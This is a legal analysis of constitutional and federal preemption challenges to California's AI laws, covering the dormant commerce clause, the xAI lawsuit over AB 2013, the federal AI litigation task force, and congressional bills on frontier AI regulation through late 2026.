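A developer that objects to a California rule can ask a court to strike it down or ask Congress to override it, rather than leave the state. In court, its two main arguments would be that California is regulating the whole country's trade and that the state is forcing companies to speak. A company's location affects the first argument but not the second. Congress could displace most of California's power over AI companies, but it had not done so by early December 2026.

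### The dormant commerce clause

The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have inferred from this a limit on the states, called the dormant commerce clause because it applies even when Congress has not acted. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) divides it into two main rules: a state may not discriminate against outsiders to protect its own businesses, and it may not place an undue burden on interstate trade, even through a law that treats everyone alike. Courts usually ask whether such a law's burden is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits, a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970).

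Courts have also sometimes barred states from regulating conduct entirely outside their borders. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the pork industry challenged California's Proposition 12, which voters approved in 2018. It banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in, wherever the farm was. California imports most of its pork, so farmers in other states would bear most of the cost. The industry argued that nearly any state law with the practical effect of controlling commerce elsewhere should be struck down. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to strike down a law simply for having practical effects in other states, because many state laws do.

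Five justices thought the producers had plausibly described a substantial burden on interstate trade, and six thought judges could weigh such a burden against a law's benefits. Only four held both views, so Proposition 12 survived. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for four justices on this point, noted that producers could change their farms, keep pork for California separate or stop selling there.

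The decision left some limits on regulating conduct elsewhere. In a passage quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the majority distinguished an earlier case about a law that directly regulated out-of-state transactions by people with "no connection to the State". According to *AIN Outlines Constitutional Guardrails to Protect Little Tech*, from the industry advocacy group American Innovators Network, states still may not tie local prices to prices elsewhere, and a footnote suggests that other parts of the Constitution may restrict a state's reach. The court did not decide what happens when two states impose conflicting requirements.

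Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* finds that none of the significant state AI laws it considers treats out-of-state companies worse than local ones. Challengers would therefore have to argue that the laws burden interstate commerce too heavily, which is harder to win. The Congressional Research Service expects that courts won't even weigh a law's burdens against its benefits unless challengers allege discrimination.

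### Research in San Francisco and models built in Texas

Suppose California requires developers to run a safety test before they finish training a model. The rule could apply either to research done in California or to any model sold to Californians, including one built in Austin.

The first version is easier to defend as ordinary state regulation. States have long regulated how factories, farms and hospitals within their borders operate. A San Francisco laboratory has a clear connection to California, and the rule gives local companies no advantage, since it doesn't apply to competitors in Texas. The people who work at the laboratory can also vote against the legislators who passed the rule, whereas Iowa pig farmers could not vote on Proposition 12.

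Proposition 12 is a closer precedent for the second version, because it also set conditions on local sales that affected production elsewhere. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* adds that technology has weakened an old objection to state internet laws. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, a federal court struck down New York's rules on online adult material because publishers could not tell which visitors were in New York. By 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring some pornography sites to check visitors' ages, websites could adapt to each state's rules. AI companies already do this in response to privacy and consumer laws.

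That argument is much weaker for rules on training. A post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, points out that farmers can build new pig pens for the California market, but a developer cannot practically build a frontier model twice. One state's preferences might therefore deny a product to all Americans. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many of the affected companies, also argues that some state proposals would impose costs on interstate commerce that far outweigh their local benefits.

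The objection applies to the San Francisco rule too, because customers in Ohio would receive whatever model California allowed the laboratory to finish. But most rules about production affect buyers in other states. If California requires safer machinery in a Fremont car factory, buyers in Ohio may pay more for the cars. That does not make the rule unconstitutional, and a court would need a reason to treat AI laboratories differently.

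The best argument that such a law would burden interstate commerce is that few companies build frontier models. If California capped the use of AI to design new models, the cap could slow several of the leading developers at once, and customers elsewhere might have no equally good substitute. A court weighing burdens and benefits would have to take that seriously, but it would also have to consider the benefit to Californians of avoiding a catastrophe. The Supreme Court has urged "extreme caution" before judges invalidate a democratically adopted law.

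On balance, a California rule on research done in San Francisco is less vulnerable to constitutional challenge than a rule on models built in Texas and sold in California. The difference is small for ordinary product rules, which are probably constitutional either way, and larger for rules on training. A training rule tied to sales would probably spread to laboratories in other states through the California effect, and that spread is developers' best argument that California is governing those laboratories. A rule tied to local research need not reach them.

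SB 53 has no location test, so it could be vulnerable if California applied it to a developer with no connection to the state. But the California Legislature provided that if a court finds one application invalid, the others remain in force, so a ruling in favor of a company in Paris could leave OpenAI's duties unchanged.

California would have a much weaker legal case if it tried to stop laboratories from leaving. In *Pike*, an Arizona official ordered a company to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona instead of at its existing plant 31 miles away in California. The Supreme Court ruled against Arizona, partly because the Court has long been suspicious of laws that require companies to do work in a state when they could do it more efficiently elsewhere. The withdrawn "AI Worker Protection" ballot measure might have faced this objection if its commission had used its power over transfers to keep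 research in California. OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in the state is less vulnerable to this objection because the company agreed to it.

### Compelled disclosure and the AB 2013 case

The First Amendment limits a government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. xAI is using it to challenge AB 2013, a California law that took effect in January 2026. The law requires developers who offer AI systems in the state to publish summaries of their training data, including its general sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data.

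The outcome depends largely on which of three tests a court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe them as follows:

- Strict scrutiny requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest. Laws rarely survive it.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
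- *Zauderer* review, named after a Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertising, allows the state to require factual and uncontroversial disclosures if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive it.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. He considered the summaries the law requires to be commercial speech because they help people compare AI models on the market. He rejected xAI's claim that the law was really meant to root out bias in training data. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test, because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* mainly for misleading advertising. He also said it was too early to know whether the law required more disclosure than necessary, and that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning.

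xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that the institute filed in July, arguing that the public needs more information about how AI systems are built. xAI asked the court on November 18 to reverse Bernal's decision, and the court had not published a ruling by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could nullify other AI disclosure laws, which could include SB 53.

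The Ninth Circuit's earlier decisions suggest that some parts of SB 53 are less vulnerable to constitutional challenge than others. In 2024, the court blocked a California law requiring social media companies to report how they handled subjects such as hate speech and misinformation, but suggested that the state could require companies to publish policies they already had. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that in November 2026 the court similarly allowed California to require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

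A model's release date and supported languages are simple facts, like a company's own emissions. A summary of the model's catastrophic risks requires more judgment and resembles the climate risk reports. California could argue that SB 53 asks developers to summarize assessments made under their own frameworks and does not require a particular conclusion. This defense is reasonable, but the state chose the definition of catastrophic risk and the topics the frameworks must cover.

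None of these arguments depends on where the developer is. xAI's main laboratory is in Palo Alto, but its First Amendment claim would be the same if the laboratory were in Austin. Location would matter more if California lost, because the state would then have to rely on subpoenas and whistleblowers instead of published documents, and the public would learn less even if officials learned much of what they needed.

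### The executive order against state AI laws

In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. It also encouraged federal agencies to explore withholding money from states with "onerous" laws. The Justice Department announced an AI Litigation Task Force the following month.

An executive order can't override a state law merely because the president disagrees with it. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, preemption normally requires an act of Congress or a valid federal rule that Congress authorized. Congress must also authorize conditions on federal funds, and those conditions must be clear and related to the program's purpose. The task force can still sue, but to win it has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

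The first major test was in Colorado, whose law on algorithmic discrimination was the only one the order singled out. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that xAI sued on April 9, 2026, claiming among other things that the law violated the First Amendment and regulated companies outside the state. The Justice Department moved to join the case later that month. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent their products from unintentionally affecting people differently by race or sex, but allowed some discrimination meant to promote diversity.

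A federal court paused enforcement of Colorado's law, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that state lawmakers advanced a narrower replacement focused more on transparency. The case shows that a federal lawsuit can put pressure on a state before a final ruling, though Colorado's governor already had doubts about the original law. The equal protection argument would be hard to use against SB 53, which does not address discrimination.

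Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department was due to publish a list of onerous state AI laws by March 11, for possible action by the task force. By early December 2026, the federal government did not appear to have sued over SB 53 or withheld money from California because of its AI laws. Claims Journal reported in January that the state's lawmakers scoffed at the federal threat, and they went on to pass several more AI laws that year.

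The administration has itself become more involved in AI safety. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trump's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. If Congress has not authorized this requirement, it does not stop California from setting its own.

### Congress moves away from preemption

Congress came closer to overriding SB 53 in mid-2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft of the Great American AI Act by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the draft would have displaced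 California's new law on frontier developers.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but Bullock (2026) judged in *Congress Should Do Something* that its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall. In July, Trahan and Obernolte turned the idea into the FRONTIER Act. Capitol Releases quotes a supporter, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, as asking that state laws remain in force until their federal replacements were ready, which suggests that the bill would still preempt state laws. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that as late as October, Democrats feared Republicans would push through a bill of their choosing after the midterm elections.

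By December, none of the three major proposals would have overridden stronger state laws:

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Approach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat | Federal approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Required safety frameworks, incident reports and government evaluators inside companies |

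All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues call the absence of preemption a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Members of both parties also support state powers. Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, welcomes the room the act leaves her state to set its own safeguards.

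None of these proposals is law, and any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January will have to be introduced again. Trahan's change of position within six months shows that a preemption clause can be dropped or restored quickly. Even a federal law that sets only minimum standards could displace a state rule if companies could not obey both. A stricter California test would probably survive, but a California order to destroy records that a federal regulator required a company to keep would not.

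### How SB 53 makes room for federal law

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. That would be true even if the act did not say so, because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme. Two other clauses in the act give the federal government influence it would not otherwise have.

Under the more unusual clause, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If the Department of Defense bought a classified model from OpenAI under a contract that barred the company from revealing the model's existence, OpenAI would not have to publish a transparency report about it, though it would still have to publish reports on its public models. The administration could therefore displace part of SB 53 without Congress if a developer agreed to such a contract, and a developer that disliked the disclosure rules might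 welcome one.

The other clause lets California accept a federal system for reporting critical safety incidents. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, even if that standard does not require reports to California. Breaking the federal standard would still violate SB 53, so California's attorney general could penalize a large developer for failing to report to a federal agency. If the federal standard became too weak, the office would have to withdraw the designation.

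California would keep the power to punish developers but could lose its first-hand information about incidents. Without incident reports, the attorney general might not know there was anything to investigate. Access to employees in San Francisco would then be more valuable, because an employee could tell the state about an incident the company had reported only to the federal government.

### Is headquarters leverage harder to preempt?

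Much of California's power over local developers comes from employment, charity and consumer laws that apply to every industry. Congress may be less willing to displace these laws than a statute aimed at AI. For example, DLA Piper's *US Federal* reports that the June draft would have spared state laws of "general applicability" while potentially displacing laws on frontier developers. The table compares that approach with the minimum standards proposed in December. Several entries are judgments about how courts would probably read such laws.

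| California power | Federal ban on state rules for AI development, sparing general laws | Federal minimum standards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53's frameworks and reports | Suspended | Continue |
| SB 53's whistleblower protection | Uncertain | Continues |
| General whistleblower law | Continues, but may protect fewer reports | Continues |
| Penalties for misleading statements | Continue | Continue |
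| Court orders changing how a laboratory tests models | Uncertain | Probably continue |
| Charity supervision | Continues | Continues |
| Proposed cap on AI designing its successors | Blocked | Allowed unless it conflicts with federal law |

The protection that general laws provide can depend on AI laws. If Congress suspended SB 53, a company that ignored its own safety framework might again be breaking no law, so employees who reported it could lose the protection of the general whistleblower law. SB 53's whistleblower sections apply only to frontier developers, so a court might not consider them general.

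The attorney general's public nuisance claim against OpenAI relies on general law, but it could lead to a court order governing how the company develops its models. OpenAI could argue that such an order amounts to state regulation of AI development. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about medical devices, ruling that a federal ban on additional state requirements also blocked ordinary negligence claims.

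Congress can displace state consumer protection law too if it uses broad enough language. When it deregulated airlines in 1978, it barred states from enforcing laws related to airlines' prices, routes or services. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that this prevented Texas from using its general consumer protection law against misleading fare advertisements. A federal AI law with similar wording could block much of the California attorney general's current work on AI.

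The idea is partly right, but the protection comes from the laws being general, wherever the companies are based. Under the June draft's approach, California could enforce its unfair competition law just as well against a Texas company that misled Californians. The proposed powers that would make the most use of a local headquarters, such as testing models during training and limiting how they design their successors, all need new laws aimed at AI. The June draft would have prevented California from imposing either of those rules on OpenAI's laboratory for three years, though the state could have kept suing the company over what it told the public.
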